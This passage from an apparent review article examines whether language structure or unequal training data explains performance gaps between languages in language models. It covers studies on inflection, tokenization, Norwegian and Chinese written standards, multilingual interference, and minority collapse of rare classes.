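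Model size is another reason for caution, because all the models above except Qwen were tiny by current standards. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) found that larger models learn impossible languages better and are less sensitive to structural features. Results from small models may therefore overstate how much structure affects current systems.

Changing one property at a time can also exaggerate its effect, because real languages often compensate. Czech can have free word order because its case endings show who does what. English with Czech word order but without such endings would be harder to interpret than Czech.

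The experiments could also underestimate structural effects, since nearly all of them change only word order. Altered English keeps the English alphabet and almost all its word forms, while Georgian differs from English in script, word structure and word order. The difficulties these differences cause could add up, or each could make the others worse, and experiments on word order alone cannot measure that combined effect.

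## Training on matched data in real languages

Researchers measure the combined effect of structural differences between real languages by training a separate model on each language, with the same design and amount of text. If the match is good, any remaining gap between the models is due to the structure of the languages. Most of this research concerns one suspected cause, complex word structure, and researchers still disagree about whether it matters.

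### Inflection in European Parliament speeches

*Inflection* is a change in a word's form that expresses grammar, as in "talk", "talks" and "talking". An English noun such as "book" has two forms, while its Turkish equivalent has at least 12. Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues tested whether inflection makes text harder to predict in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (2018). They trained and tested a separate model for each of 21 languages, using versions of the same European Parliament speeches. The speeches ran to about 750,000 words in English but 520,000 in Finnish, which often uses word endings where English uses separate words such as "in" and "from".

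As a rough measure of inflection, the researchers counted the grammatical categories that a language's word forms distinguish, such as the third person singular of the present tense. Languages with more categories were harder for an LSTM that read text one character at a time, with a rank correlation of 0.59. The researchers then replaced every word with its dictionary form, so that "talks" became "talk", and trained new models. The correlation fell to −0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These are the LSTM's errors in bits per English character for five of the languages:

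| Language | Inflectional categories | Original text | Dictionary forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| German | 38 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 71 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Czech | 195 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Finnish | 198 | 1.05 | 0.79 |

Finnish went from 24% harder than English to 5% easier, so its endings must account for the difference. But inflection was not the only factor, since German was about as hard as Finnish even though it has only a fifth as many inflectional categories.

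The experiment does not show why endings raise the error, and Cotterell and colleagues left the question open. Some endings carry information that the English sentence leaves out, which gives the model more to predict. Others are redundant, as when both the subject and the verb mark the plural, and a better model could predict them from context. Only error from the redundant endings would reflect a weakness in the model, but removing all endings lowers the error whichever kind caused it.

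### The same languages with better models

A year later, Mielke and colleagues repeated the analysis with better models and more languages. They added 106 Bibles in 62 languages, which brought the total to 69, and trained on verses that all the Bibles share. To separate the difficulty of a language from the content of a passage, they used the formula

$$y_{ij} = n_i \cdot e^{d_j} \cdot e^{\epsilon_{ij}}$$

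Here $y_{ij}$ is the model's total surprise at passage $i$ in language $j$, $n_i$ is the amount of information in the passage, $d_j$ is the difficulty of the language and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is random variation. If $d$ is 0.05 higher for one language than for another, the model's total surprise at the same passage is also about 5% higher.

Difficulty no longer correlated significantly with the number of inflectional categories. The coefficient was 0.09 for models that read parts of words and 0.11 for models that read characters. Category counts were not available for all the Bible languages, so this test covered only the same 21 European Parliament languages as before. The main change was in the models. Finnish, which has the most categories, had become much easier. Mielke and colleagues suspect that a few such extreme cases had produced the original correlation. If better tuning made Finnish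 easier, the earlier models must have been missing predictable patterns.

For the Bibles, the best predictor of difficulty was the number of distinct words in the training text, but only for models that read parts of words. Character models had more trouble with languages whose text was longer. The vocabulary effect may arise because a Bible is too short for a model to learn all the units that a large vocabulary requires. If so, the effect is due partly to the language's structure and partly to scarce data, and it should shrink as the text grows.

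In the European Parliament data, languages with more inflectional categories also tended to have more distinct words, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Mielke and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the original claim may still be right.

The differences between languages were modest. Across all the Bibles, the standard deviation of $d$ was 0.076 for models that read parts of words. An increase of that size means about 8% more surprisal for the same verse. Part of the variation came from differences between translations, since the 11 German Bibles alone had a standard deviation of about 0.05.

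Original and translated sentences were equally hard for the models when the training text contained equal parts of both. Original sentences had at first seemed about 3% harder, but those models had learned mostly from translations. If translated text had been simpler, the comparison would have favoured languages with more translated speeches.

### Agglutinative and fusional languages

Languages with rich word structure build their words in different ways. *Agglutinative* languages tend to string together pieces that each have one meaning. In the Turkish word "arabaları" ("the cars", as an object), "araba" means "car", "lar" marks the plural and "ı" marks the object. *Fusional* languages tend to express several meanings with one piece. In the Czech word "kočku" ("cat", as an object), the ending "u" marks both the singular and the object. English also counts as fusional, and many languages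 have features of both types.

In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) compared the two types using 1,989 small models from Tyler Chang and colleagues, each trained on one of 252 languages. Each language had up to 12 models, one for each combination of three model sizes (4.6 to 29.5 million parameters) and four amounts of text (1 million to 1 billion tokens). With model size and the number of tokens held constant, the models still had higher perplexity on agglutinative languages. Language type still significantly predicted perplexity after they controlled for language family (p = 0.02).

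Arnett and Bergen first considered the explanation that tokenizers split agglutinative words in the wrong places. A good split falls between meaningful parts, so "books" should become "book" and "s", not "boo" and "ks". They tested tokenizers for 22 languages on one known boundary per word, excluding words that the tokenizer left whole. On average, the tokenizers split at the boundary in 66.3% of agglutinative words and 53.3% of fusional ones, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The share of correct splits also had no significant correlation with perplexity.

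Tokenizer efficiency explained little more. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same text, but token count did not correlate with perplexity. A measure of how evenly a text uses the tokenizer's vocabulary accounted for about 3% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10% for language type.

The remaining explanation was that equal numbers of tokens do not mean equal amounts of content. To test it, Arnett and Bergen used Goldfish, a later set of single-language models covering 350 languages. Its builders used each language's byte premium to match the training text by content. For example, *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) notes that the smallest Burmese model was trained on 25 megabytes of Burmese, the equivalent of 5 megabytes of English. The larger models were trained on the equivalent of 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes of English,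 where enough text existed.

Across the 154 Goldfish languages that Arnett and Bergen classified, average perplexity was 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that word structure does not make any language harder or easier for a model, and that performance gaps between languages come from differences in the amount of data.

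### Whether matching by content closed the gap

The Goldfish result does not justify such a strong conclusion, because a non-significant difference does not prove equality. The agglutinative average was still 8% higher, and the reported p-value of 0.077 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point lower to 23 points higher. The data are therefore compatible with both no gap and a gap of 17%. The interval may be even wider, because the published t statistic of 1.180 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.24.

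The gap could also have stopped being statistically significant without shrinking. The earlier analysis counted up to 12 models of the same language as separate data points, which makes significance easier to reach. The Goldfish analysis was a t-test on about 150 languages. Arnett and Bergen do not give averages for the earlier models, so readers cannot compare the sizes of the two gaps.

*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) lists other differences between the two analyses. The Goldfish models covered a different set of languages, were trained on different text, and had larger vocabularies and tokenizers trained on more text. Only three languages appear in the tests of all three explanations. It is therefore impossible to tell which change, if any, narrowed the gap.

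They propose a cleaner experiment that trains two models on each language, with the same design and tokenizer. One would get 10 megabytes of raw text and the other 10 megabytes multiplied by the byte premium. Testing both on the same text would show how much the correction helps within each language, without comparing scores across languages.

Judging by Arnett and Bergen's own figures, the correction made little difference. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same text, so models trained on equal numbers of tokens received about 3.4% less content in those languages. On a learning curve, that raises the reducible error by 0.7% with $\alpha = 0.2$ and by 1.7% with $\alpha = 0.5$. Individual languages may have lost much more, but the average shortfall seems too small to explain a robust gap. Better tokenizers or a different mix of languages are more likely to explain any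 narrowing of the gap.

The metric is also a problem, because Arnett and Bergen describe their scores as perplexities, which are not comparable across tokenizers. However, *Apples to Apples?* lists Goldfish among the projects that used sentence-level NLL on translated text. If the two averages are totals per sentence, this objection is weaker and the 8% difference is easier to interpret. Poelman and colleagues would still object to comparing totals, because a sentence and its translation are different texts even when they mean the same thing.

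Poelman and colleagues also doubt that Arnett and Bergen ruled out badly placed token boundaries. The test checked only the boundary between the stem and what follows it, so a tokenizer received a full score for splitting "gathered" into single letters, or "arabaları" into "araba" and "ları". Averages for agglutinative and fusional languages hid large differences within each type. English had the second-highest score of all 22 languages, and five fusional languages scored higher than Turkish. When Poelman and colleagues checked every boundary in 13 languages, neither type did consistently better. But they argue that one missed boundary between two endings can do more harm in a long Turkish word than several misses in a short English one, because the endings are short and easily lose their meaning.

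### Choices inside a word

Poelman and colleagues offer a different explanation for the gap. Predicting the next token is harder when many tokens are plausible. Using European Parliament speeches in 21 languages, they counted how many different tokens can appear next to a given token inside words. The average was 2.1 for English, 3.0 for Spanish and 4.6 for Czech. The three agglutinative languages had the highest values, from 6.3 for Estonian to 7.1 for Finnish. In these languages, the possible neighbours were also more evenly distributed, which makes prediction harder still. Lithuanian, a fusional language, scored almost as high as Estonian, so a gradual scale fits the data better than a division into two types.

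If this explanation is right, word structure does make prediction harder for models that process tokens. But Poelman and colleagues did not test it by training models, and the counts depend on how a particular tokenizer splits words. A tokenizer that kept more Finnish words whole would leave fewer choices inside words but more choices between them. The difficulty would be intrinsic if it remained under the best possible design, but the measure cannot show whether it would.

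Poelman and colleagues also object to treating data size and word structure as rival explanations. Long words take more bytes to write, so a byte premium partly reflects word structure. In their view, giving an agglutinative language more bytes compensates for its word structure and does not show that word structure is irrelevant. The disagreement is partly about what counts as more data. A language with long words needs more storage for the same content, but someone collecting text for it does not necessarily need more stories or news articles than for English.

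### Training on translations of the same text

The Goldfish models were trained on similar amounts of content in each language, but the content itself differed, so one language's text might be mostly news and another's mostly religious writing. The ParalleLM models, which *Apples to Apples?* used to compare metrics, avoid this difference because they were trained on translations of the same sentences. The main collection has about 2.3 million sentences in each of ten languages. These sentences contain 19.1 million words in English but only 12.0 million in Finnish and 11.9 million in Korean, so matching the languages by word count would have given Finnish about 60% more content than English.

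Some differences between languages remained, such as the gap between English and German described earlier. But the ranking of the ten languages by sentence-level NLL varied more across three sets of test sentences than rankings by the other metrics did. The researchers regard this as a strength, because the other metrics mostly reflect text length, which changes little between test sets. The experiment therefore doesn't produce a fixed order of difficulty, and a language that was hard for these models on one kind of text could be easier on another.

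Matching the content this closely limits the available training text. Film and television subtitles make up about 87% of the words in the ten-language collection, and most of the rest is the Bible. A larger collection, with about 400 million words per language, covers only English, Arabic and Chinese and consists mainly of United Nations documents. Neither collection resembles the web text that current models learn from.

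*MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger collection, with a trillion tokens of training text translated across 36 languages. This is large enough to test whether the disadvantage of languages with many word forms fades as the amount of text grows, as it should if the Bibles were simply too short. But translating this much text requires software, and the patterns it introduces could make the languages look more alike than they are in text written by native speakers.

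### When languages share a model

Separate models show how hard each language is by itself, but most people use models trained on many languages together. In a shared model, training on one language can improve or worsen performance in another. Researchers call the harmful effect *interference*. If two languages have very different structures, a parameter change that improves prediction in one may worsen it in the other. The *curse of multilinguality* is the decline in performance as more languages share the same parameters. Shani and colleagues report that it most affects languages with little text and languages unlike the others in the model.

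Chang and colleagues, who trained the 1,989 models described above, also studied multilingual training under controlled conditions. Shani and colleagues report that, in this study, adding related languages improved results for languages with little text but could harm languages with a lot of it. This makes sense because a language with plenty of text gains less from a related language but still has to share the model's capacity.

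Interference and transfer can therefore create a gap between two languages that have equal amounts of data and are equally easy to learn separately. Basque has no known relatives, so it would benefit less from transfer than Spanish would in the same model, even with equal amounts of training data. The earlier equation would count this gap as structural, although it results from the choice of languages to train together rather than from any difficulty in Basque itself.

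The same problem complicates another of Arnett and Bergen's results. Across five families of multilingual models, they found that fusional languages did better on benchmarks, even after controlling for language family and each language's share of the training data. But many fusional languages are European and have well-resourced relatives in the same model. Controlling for a language's own data does not account for help from its relatives, so this result is weaker evidence about word structure than the comparison of single-language models.

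Languages also share the tokenizer's limited vocabulary. In early experiments for *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026), which trained small models on English and Spanish, a vocabulary of 52,000 tokens was too small for the bilingual text. The researchers raised the limit to 80,000 for all their models because the smaller vocabulary might have split words into more pieces in the bilingual models. If a study used the same small vocabulary for one language and for two, researchers could mistake the effect of this extra splitting for interference inside the model.

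For many small languages, the single-language Goldfish models predict text better than much larger multilingual models do, so a lack of available text cannot fully explain the multilingual models' poor predictions. Interference, the tokenizer and a small share of the training mixture could all contribute, and each is a design choice. But the separately trained Goldfish models do no better than guessing on reasoning tests. Shani and colleagues recommend a compromise in which each language, or group of similar languages, has some parameters of its own and shares the rest.

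### How much design can explain

Shani and colleagues argue that gaps between languages rarely reflect intrinsic difficulty. They blame interference in shared models, tokenizers and encodings that break some languages into fragments, and training mixtures and tests that rely on wrong estimates of how much content a model has seen. In their view, word structure has no fixed effect and can look harmful with one tokenizer or amount of data and mostly harmless with another. The change in the results for Finnish between the two studies of European Parliament speeches fits this view well.

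Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite Arnett and Bergen to support the claim that word structure, a large vocabulary and syntax each matter much less once researchers control for data and tokenization. Of these, Arnett and Bergen tested only word structure, and their main result is the inconclusive comparison of Goldfish models.

Shani and colleagues also rely on studies in which tokenizers that keep meaningful word parts intact reduced the gaps. Arnett and Bergen list similar successes in Latvian, Arabic and Hebrew, among others, but also studies of German, Czech, Turkish and Spanish in which such tokenizers brought no benefit. Korean appears among both the successes and the failures. If a better tokenizer closes a gap, the original tokenizer's design caused it. If it doesn't, the difficulty may be intrinsic, or the right design may not exist yet, so intrinsic difficulty is hard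 to prove or rule out.

The small size of the remaining differences is a better argument for their position. A language one standard deviation harder than average in the Bible study is 8% harder. If half of the average error can't be removed with more data, and that amount is the same for this language and an average one, this language has 16% more reducible error. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a model would need about 2.1 times as much data to compensate. That could matter when comparing Finnish and Danish, which have broadly similar amounts of text, but it is tiny next to the roughly 3,600-fold difference between English and Swahili in the collection that Longpre and colleagues used.

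This estimate comes from languages that have at least a complete Bible and a settled writing system. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that standard datasets underrepresent endangered languages, and that inconsistent spelling and very scarce text could produce patterns in those languages that do not appear in larger ones.

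## Natural experiments with existing languages and models

Matching training data requires training new models, which is why most of the models in the last section were small. Natural experiments avoid this training by comparing existing languages and models.

Nobody designed the differences between existing languages or models as a test, so each comparison needs an assumption. Comparing two closely related language varieties with unequal amounts of text assumes that both are equally hard to learn and that their tests are equally hard. Comparing model families assumes that they differ mainly in their data. Comparing languages by number of speakers assumes that no other factor correlated with that number, such as translation quality, explains the result.

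### Bokmål and Nynorsk

Norwegian has two official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. According to *NorEval* (2025), a set of Norwegian tests, 10–15% of Norwegians use Nynorsk. The two standards look much alike. For example, "Give a brief summary of the following text" is "Gi et kortfattet sammendrag av følgende tekst" in Bokmål and "Gje eit kortfatta samandrag av følgande tekst" in Nynorsk. *Large-Scale Contextualised Language Modelling for Norwegian* (2021) reports that in September 2020 the Bokmål Wikipedia had 160 million words and the Nynorsk one had 40 million. If the two standards are equally hard for a model to learn, a lower score in Nynorsk should come from the scarcity of Nynorsk text.

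Mikhailov, Mæhlum and colleagues (2025), in *A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian*, tested 11 models in both standards. On commonsense questions, ten of them did better in Bokmål, by 5 to 12 percentage points, and the other one was close to guessing. But on quizzes from NRK, the national broadcaster, ten of the 11 did better in Nynorsk. These are the results for one of the stronger models, NorwAI-Mistral-7B:

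| Test | Bokmål questions | Nynorsk questions | Bokmål score | Nynorsk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 998 | 95 | 54.2% | 43.2% |
| Elementary science | 376 | 90 | 49.2% | 38.9% |
| NRK quizzes | 3,600 | 1,330 | 55.2% | 65.2% |

The lead in Nynorsk is too large to be due to chance, and it does not depend on the wording of the prompt. *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024) tested a larger model, NorMistral-11B, with five prompts, and the model scored higher in Nynorsk with all five.

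Scarcity cannot explain why models do better on the quiz in Nynorsk, the written standard with less text. More likely, the Nynorsk quiz questions are easier. Each test is much smaller in Nynorsk than in Bokmål, so the two versions do not cover the same content. Harder Nynorsk questions could likewise explain part of the Bokmål lead in commonsense and science. The agreement between ten models does not rule this out, because all ten answered the same 95 Nynorsk questions.

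*NorEval* found a similar split among 19 models. The models generally did better in Bokmål on commonsense, science and truthfulness questions, but not on quizzes or on completing idioms. GPT-SW3-6.7B, the best model on idioms, completed 59.7% of those in Bokmål and 69.7% of those in Nynorsk. The benchmark includes only idioms that occur at least 100 times in the National Library's texts. If the library holds less Nynorsk, as seems likely, this rule may have left only the best-known Nynorsk idioms.

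The origin of the training text matters as well as the amount. Idahl and colleagues trained four models that differed only in their Norwegian text. The two trained on native text did better on idioms and NRK quizzes than the two trained on translations from English, in both Bokmål and Nynorsk. On commonsense and science questions, the models trained on translations were ahead later in training. The number of Nynorsk words in the training data therefore does not measure how much a model could have learned about Norway.

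Bokmål text may also partly make up for missing Nynorsk text. *NorBench* (2023) cites earlier studies in which a single model for both standards worked well on several tasks. A small performance gap between the standards could mean that transfer works, even if scarcity would badly harm a model trained on Nynorsk alone.

### Simplified and Traditional Chinese

Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use Traditional ones. Most characters convert one to one, but some everyday words differ between regions. The words for pineapple and computer mouse are "boluo" and "shubiao" on the mainland, but "fengli" and "huashu" in Taiwan.

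Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, gave 11 models, all now old, definitions of 110 items whose names differ by region and asked for the word. Ten of the 11 gave the right regional word more often when asked in Simplified Chinese; the exception was Breeze, a model made for Traditional Chinese. All 11 used the other region's word more often when asked in Traditional Chinese. On average, a model used the other region's word in at least three of 15 attempts for 37.5 of the terms in Traditional Chinese and 4.4 in Simplified.

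GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave answers that matched neither region's word about equally often in both scripts. They could identify the items about equally well in either script but often gave the mainland word when asked in Traditional Chinese, so the gap was mainly due to regional vocabulary.

Developers had not fully disclosed their training text, so Lyu and colleagues tried to trace the errors to data by counting the words in nine public text collections. In the Traditional Chinese collections, the Taiwanese word was usually far more common than the mainland one. But for the terms that at least half of the models got from the wrong region, the Taiwanese word was underrepresented even in these collections. Comparing rarer and more common words within one script gives better evidence of scarcity than comparing the two scripts. It also suggests that converting mainland text into Traditional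 characters would not help, since the converted text would still contain the mainland words.

A second task gave the opposite result. Lyu and colleagues listed ten mainland and ten Taiwanese names and asked the models to pick the employee who seemed best qualified. An unbiased model would decline to choose, but most models chose, and they picked Taiwanese names more often. A name's popularity in its region did not explain the preference, and for most models neither did its frequency in web text. The characters in the names explained some of it. Models tended to pick the surname they rated more probable when shown only the given name.

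When the list contained three names, each in both scripts, most models switched to favouring the Simplified form. Most of the tokenizers split Traditional names into more tokens, and Lyu and colleagues think this probably contributes to the bias. They did not test this by changing a tokenizer, and three names is a very small sample. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the causes, because a character's frequency in the training data affects both how the tokenizer splits it and the probability the model assigns to it.

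### The same languages in differently balanced models

Comparing models on the same language avoids the problem of unequal tests across languages. An intrinsically hard language should be hard for every model of a similar kind, so if it is hard only for models trained on little of it, scarcity is the better explanation.

*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison possible with a test of *negative polarity items*, words such as "anymore" and "ever" that need a negation or a similar context. In standard English, "She does not drink milk anymore" is correct, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not. Such words are fairly rare, so a model needs a lot of text to learn the rule. The test has 12,866 sentence pairs in 33 languages, and a model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

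Across languages, accuracy rose significantly with the amount of text in Common Crawl for the Aya, Llama and Qwen models, but not for Gemma and Apertus, whose developers put more emphasis on covering many languages. Every multilingual model scored at least 98% in English. These are some of the scores in percent, with a single-language Goldfish model for comparison:

| Model | English | Slovak | Icelandic |
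|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, 32 billion parameters | 98.6 | 82.7 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.1 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 98.1 | 76.5 | 66.0 |
| Apertus, 8 billion | 98.6 | 93.5 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 98.6 | 87.4 | 91.5 |
| Goldfish, 1 GB of text | 92.9 | 96.3 | 91.5 |

Icelandic was the hardest language on average for the multilingual models, and Aya did little better than guessing. Yet a Gemma model one-eighth the size of Aya reached 91.5%, and so did a tiny Goldfish model trained only on Icelandic. Goldfish models get about the same amount of content in each language, and they did almost as well in Icelandic as in English. Icelandic grammar therefore cannot be the main reason for Aya's low score, which must come from its training data or something else in how its developers built it.

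The Norwegian results support the same conclusion. Goldfish models trained on 100 megabytes of each written standard scored 83.7% in Bokmål and 80.0% in Nynorsk, while Aya scored 86.0% and 63.3%. But there are only 43 Bokmål pairs and 30 Nynorsk pairs, so the Goldfish difference amounts to about one sentence pair.

The comparison's main weakness is that most developers have not disclosed their data mixtures. Güven and colleagues had information on the language mixture only for Apertus and Goldfish, so they used Common Crawl as a stand-in. The model families also differ in tokenizers and training methods, any of which could help with Icelandic. The lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence of balance, because with 33 languages a correlation below about 0.34 is not statistically significant. High scores also leave less room for a correlation, but this cannot be the whole explanation,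 because the smallest Gemma model averaged 87.9%, well below the largest Llama model's 94.6%.

Rankings of the languages are less reliable because the sentence pairs in different languages are not translations of each other. A simple model that predicts each word from the four before it solved 92% of the Hungarian pairs but only 33% of the Bokmål ones. Large models also made more errors on pairs that this simple model got wrong.

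### Structural effects that unequal data can hide

Güven and colleagues also tested whether models do better on languages in which words like "nobody" nearly always need a negation. In Polish, for example, "nobody came" is "nikt nie przyszedł", literally "nobody not came". English words like "ever" are less predictable because they also occur in questions and comparisons, so languages like Polish should be easier on this test. The Goldfish models, trained on equal amounts of data for each language, scored about 3 points higher on such languages, while the multilingual models scored only 0.3 points higher. The effect is small and may partly reflect easier sentence pairs, but a clearer difference with equal data is what one would expect if unequal data can hide structural differences.

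Turkish shows the effect of structure more clearly. Güven and colleagues tested the ParalleLM models, which train on translations of the same text, at several points during training. In six of the seven languages, accuracy levelled off by the fifth checkpoint. The Turkish model did not rise above chance until the fourth. Because the models trained on the same content, a shortage of Turkish data cannot explain the delay.

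Güven and colleagues think the tokenizer is the likely cause of the delay. Turkish usually expresses negation with a suffix inside the verb, so "yaptı" means "did" and "yapmadı" means "didn't do". A tokenizer that does not separate "ma" from the rest of the verb obscures the negation that the model needs to detect. If they are right, the delay results from the tokenizer's design, and a tokenizer that always split off the suffix should remove it.

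More training text also seems to remove the gap between languages. Goldfish models trained on 100 megabytes of text scored lowest on Turkish, at 62.7%, against 86.3% for English. With 1 gigabyte, they scored 93.2% on Turkish and 92.9% on English. A researcher who tested only the 100-megabyte models would have found a large structural effect that is absent from the 1-gigabyte models.

### Languages with more speakers

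The number of speakers varies enormously between languages, and researchers don't control it. Linguists have argued that large communities include more adult learners, who struggle with complicated grammar, so widely spoken languages should become simpler over time. Koplenig and Wolfer (2023), in *Languages with more speakers tend to be harder to (machine-)learn*, tested whether such languages are easier for machines to learn and found that they tend to be harder.

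Their first study used 3,853 documents in 1,293 languages. As a learner reads more of a document, it needs fewer bits to predict each symbol. After $l$ symbols, the average is approximately

$$r(l) = h + A\,\frac{\log l}{l^{\,b}}$$

where $h$ is the floor and $b$ sets how fast the learner approaches it. A low $b$ means slow learning. The three learners ranged from a simple model that counts short sequences to a neural network. Koplenig and Wolfer ran 2,430 regressions for each learner, with different combinations of controls such as language family, region and script. In every one, more speakers went with a lower $b$.

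Many of these documents were short, and some languages had far more of them than others. The second study therefore used Bible verses, 5,000 from the New Testament in 504 languages and 15,000 from the Old Testament in 138. The researchers divided the verses into ten parts, trained seven kinds of learner on one part, then two, and so on up to nine, and measured error on the tenth. They counted a language as harder if error fell more steeply as they added text, because the learner still had more to learn.

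Related or neighbouring languages resemble each other, so they are not independent evidence. Once family relationships were accounted for, the number of speakers explained about 8% of the variation in difficulty for the New Testament and 22% for the Old Testament. One of the two transformers showed no significant effect on the New Testament but did on the Old Testament, where three times as many verses were available. Also controlling for geographical distance changed the results little.

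Models still usually do best in widely spoken languages because those languages have far more text, whereas the Bible study held the text constant. If widely spoken languages are also harder to model, the effect of scarcity can be larger than the whole performance gap between large and small languages. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions wrong in a small language and 10% in a large one, but would get only 8% wrong in the small language with as much data. Scarcity then accounts for 22 points (30 − 8) and structure for −2 (8 − 10), which add up to the 20-point gap.

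The pattern could still have other causes. Bible translations into small languages may use plainer or more uniform wording, and the researchers controlled for this only indirectly, with measures such as how endangered a language is. A shallow learning curve can also mean that a learner has stopped improving, rather than that it has already learned the language, though this problem does not affect the first study. The largest learner had only about 6.5 million parameters. Koplenig and Wolfer did not identify which features of large languages cause the difficulty, so developers do not yet know what to fix.

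### Typology in translation systems

None of this shows whether structure still matters in large systems that people use. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) had two such systems, NLLB-200 and Tower+, translate from seven languages into 52 others (364 pairs) and scored the results by overlap with a human translation. They estimated how the score depended on the amount of web text in the target language, whether the two languages shared a script, how distantly they were related, and two structural features. The first feature was the variety of words in a text, which tends to be high in languages with many word endings. The second was *head-finality*, the tendency to put the main word of a phrase last, as Japanese does with its verbs.

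Head-final languages scored lower in both NLLB-200 and Tower+, even after the researchers controlled for web text and script. Varied vocabulary had a significant effect only in Tower+. Together, the two structural features raised the share of variation explained from 34% to 40% for NLLB-200 and from 67% to 71% for Tower+. The largest factor by far in Tower+ was whether its developers had officially included the language in their translation training, which alone explained almost half of the variation.

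The structural effects could be smaller than they look. Hirak and colleagues could not reliably reconstruct how much NLLB-200 had trained on each language, so they used web text as a rough estimate. If head-final languages have less translated text than their presence on the web suggests, an effect of scarce data will look like an effect of structure. The score also counts matching characters and words, so it may not be comparable between languages such as Japanese and Spanish. The structural features belong to the target language, so the 364 results contain only 52 independent cases, which makes the effects look more certain than they are.

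Part of the effect may also come from how the systems search for a translation. They build it from left to right and keep only a few of the most probable beginnings. When Hirak and colleagues increased the number of beginnings NLLB-200 kept from one to seven, the model's probability for its translations rose, especially for head-final languages and those with varied vocabulary. A narrow search seems to suit these languages less well, and this part of the effect would be an artefact of the system's design. However, the structural features did not predict how much the wider search improved the match with human translations.

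## Effects of frequency inside the model

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing what models get right and wrong. Researchers can also examine how a model's internal vectors for rare words, names, facts and languages differ from those for common ones.

### How rare classes merge

A classifier turns an input, such as a photograph, into a vector $h$. Its last layer holds one vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, and the class with the largest dot product $w_k \cdot h$ gets the highest probability. A language model predicts its next token in the same way, with one output vector for each token in its vocabulary.

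*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) examines how the class vectors change when some classes have many more training examples than others. The ratio $R$ is the number of examples in each majority class divided by the number in each minority class. When $R = 1$, long training spreads the vectors evenly, and with ten classes every pair is about 96 degrees apart. As $R$ grows, the majority's examples account for a larger share of the error that training minimizes. Training also includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters, which prevents the vectors from growing until every class is well separated. Moving majority vectors apart then lowers the error more than moving minority vectors apart, so the angles between minority vectors shrink. Past a certain $R$, the minority vectors have the same direction and length, which Fang and colleagues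 call *minority collapse*. The network then gives all the minority classes equal probability, whatever the input.

They confirmed the prediction on two collections of small images with ten classes each. They kept every image of some classes and randomly removed images from the others, and the vectors for the reduced classes merged once $R$ was large enough. They chose which classes to make rare, so intrinsic difficulty cannot explain the result.

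In another test, each minority class had only five or six images. Increasing each majority class from the same size to 1,000 times that size lowered the networks' accuracy on the minority classes, in some cases to below 10%, even though the minority data stayed the same.

Repeating the minority images recovered part of the lost accuracy. In one network, it raised accuracy on five minority classes from 20% to 57%. Repeats contain no new information, so this part of the loss came from how much weight training gave to each class, which developers choose. But repeating the images often enough to equalise the number of images per class never gave the best accuracy.

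The theory models only the last layer, on the strong assumption that the rest of the network can produce any vector $h$ up to a certain length. It describes networks trained for a very long time (350 passes through the images in the experiments). The proof covers only the limit as $R$ goes to infinity, while the finite threshold comes from numerical solutions and experiments. According to *Imbalance Trouble* (2022), the threshold depends critically on weight decay. With strong weight decay, the vectors merged at an $R$ of about 100. With weight decay ten times weaker, they merged only at an $R$ above 1,000, and with none they would not merge at any finite $R$.

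Confusion between rare classes can also be temporary. In a small example in *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a network first learned to distinguish the majority classes from each other, then the majority from the minority, and finally the minority classes from each other. It eventually classified everything correctly, but if training had stopped early, the minority classes would have looked impossible to separate.

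### Rare tokens in language models

Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that language models violate most of these assumptions. Their models learned from simple stories with 29,233 distinct tokens, but the vectors had at most 1,024 dimensions, too few for all the tokens to be equally far apart. The same context can also come before different tokens, and language models are usually trained for only a few passes over their text. Larger and longer-trained models came closer to an even spread of vectors but did not reach the ideal pattern. Wu and Papyan measured all tokens together, so we cannot tell from their results whether the vectors for rare tokens merged.

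In image classifiers, the internal representations of all examples in a class also become nearly identical. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, found nothing like this in 14 language models. In 13 of them, differences between contexts followed by the same token accounted for 79–91% of the variation in representations, and in the other they accounted for 69%. The theory of minority collapse therefore cannot apply to language models unchanged. However, Abrahao included only tokens that appeared at least 50 times in the text, which excludes the rarest.

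The closest evidence of collapse in language models concerns tokens that never appear in training. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved that, under a simple training method, the distance between the output vectors of two such tokens changes at each step as follows:

$$\text{new distance} \le (1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p) \times \text{old distance}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, $r$ is the maximum length of $h$, and $p$ is the highest probability that the model gives to either token. Neither token is ever the right answer, so as the model learns, $p$ approaches zero and weight decay pulls the vectors together. With $\eta = 0.001$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $p$ near zero, each step removes 0.01% of the remaining distance between them, and less than 1% of the original distance remains after 50,000 steps.

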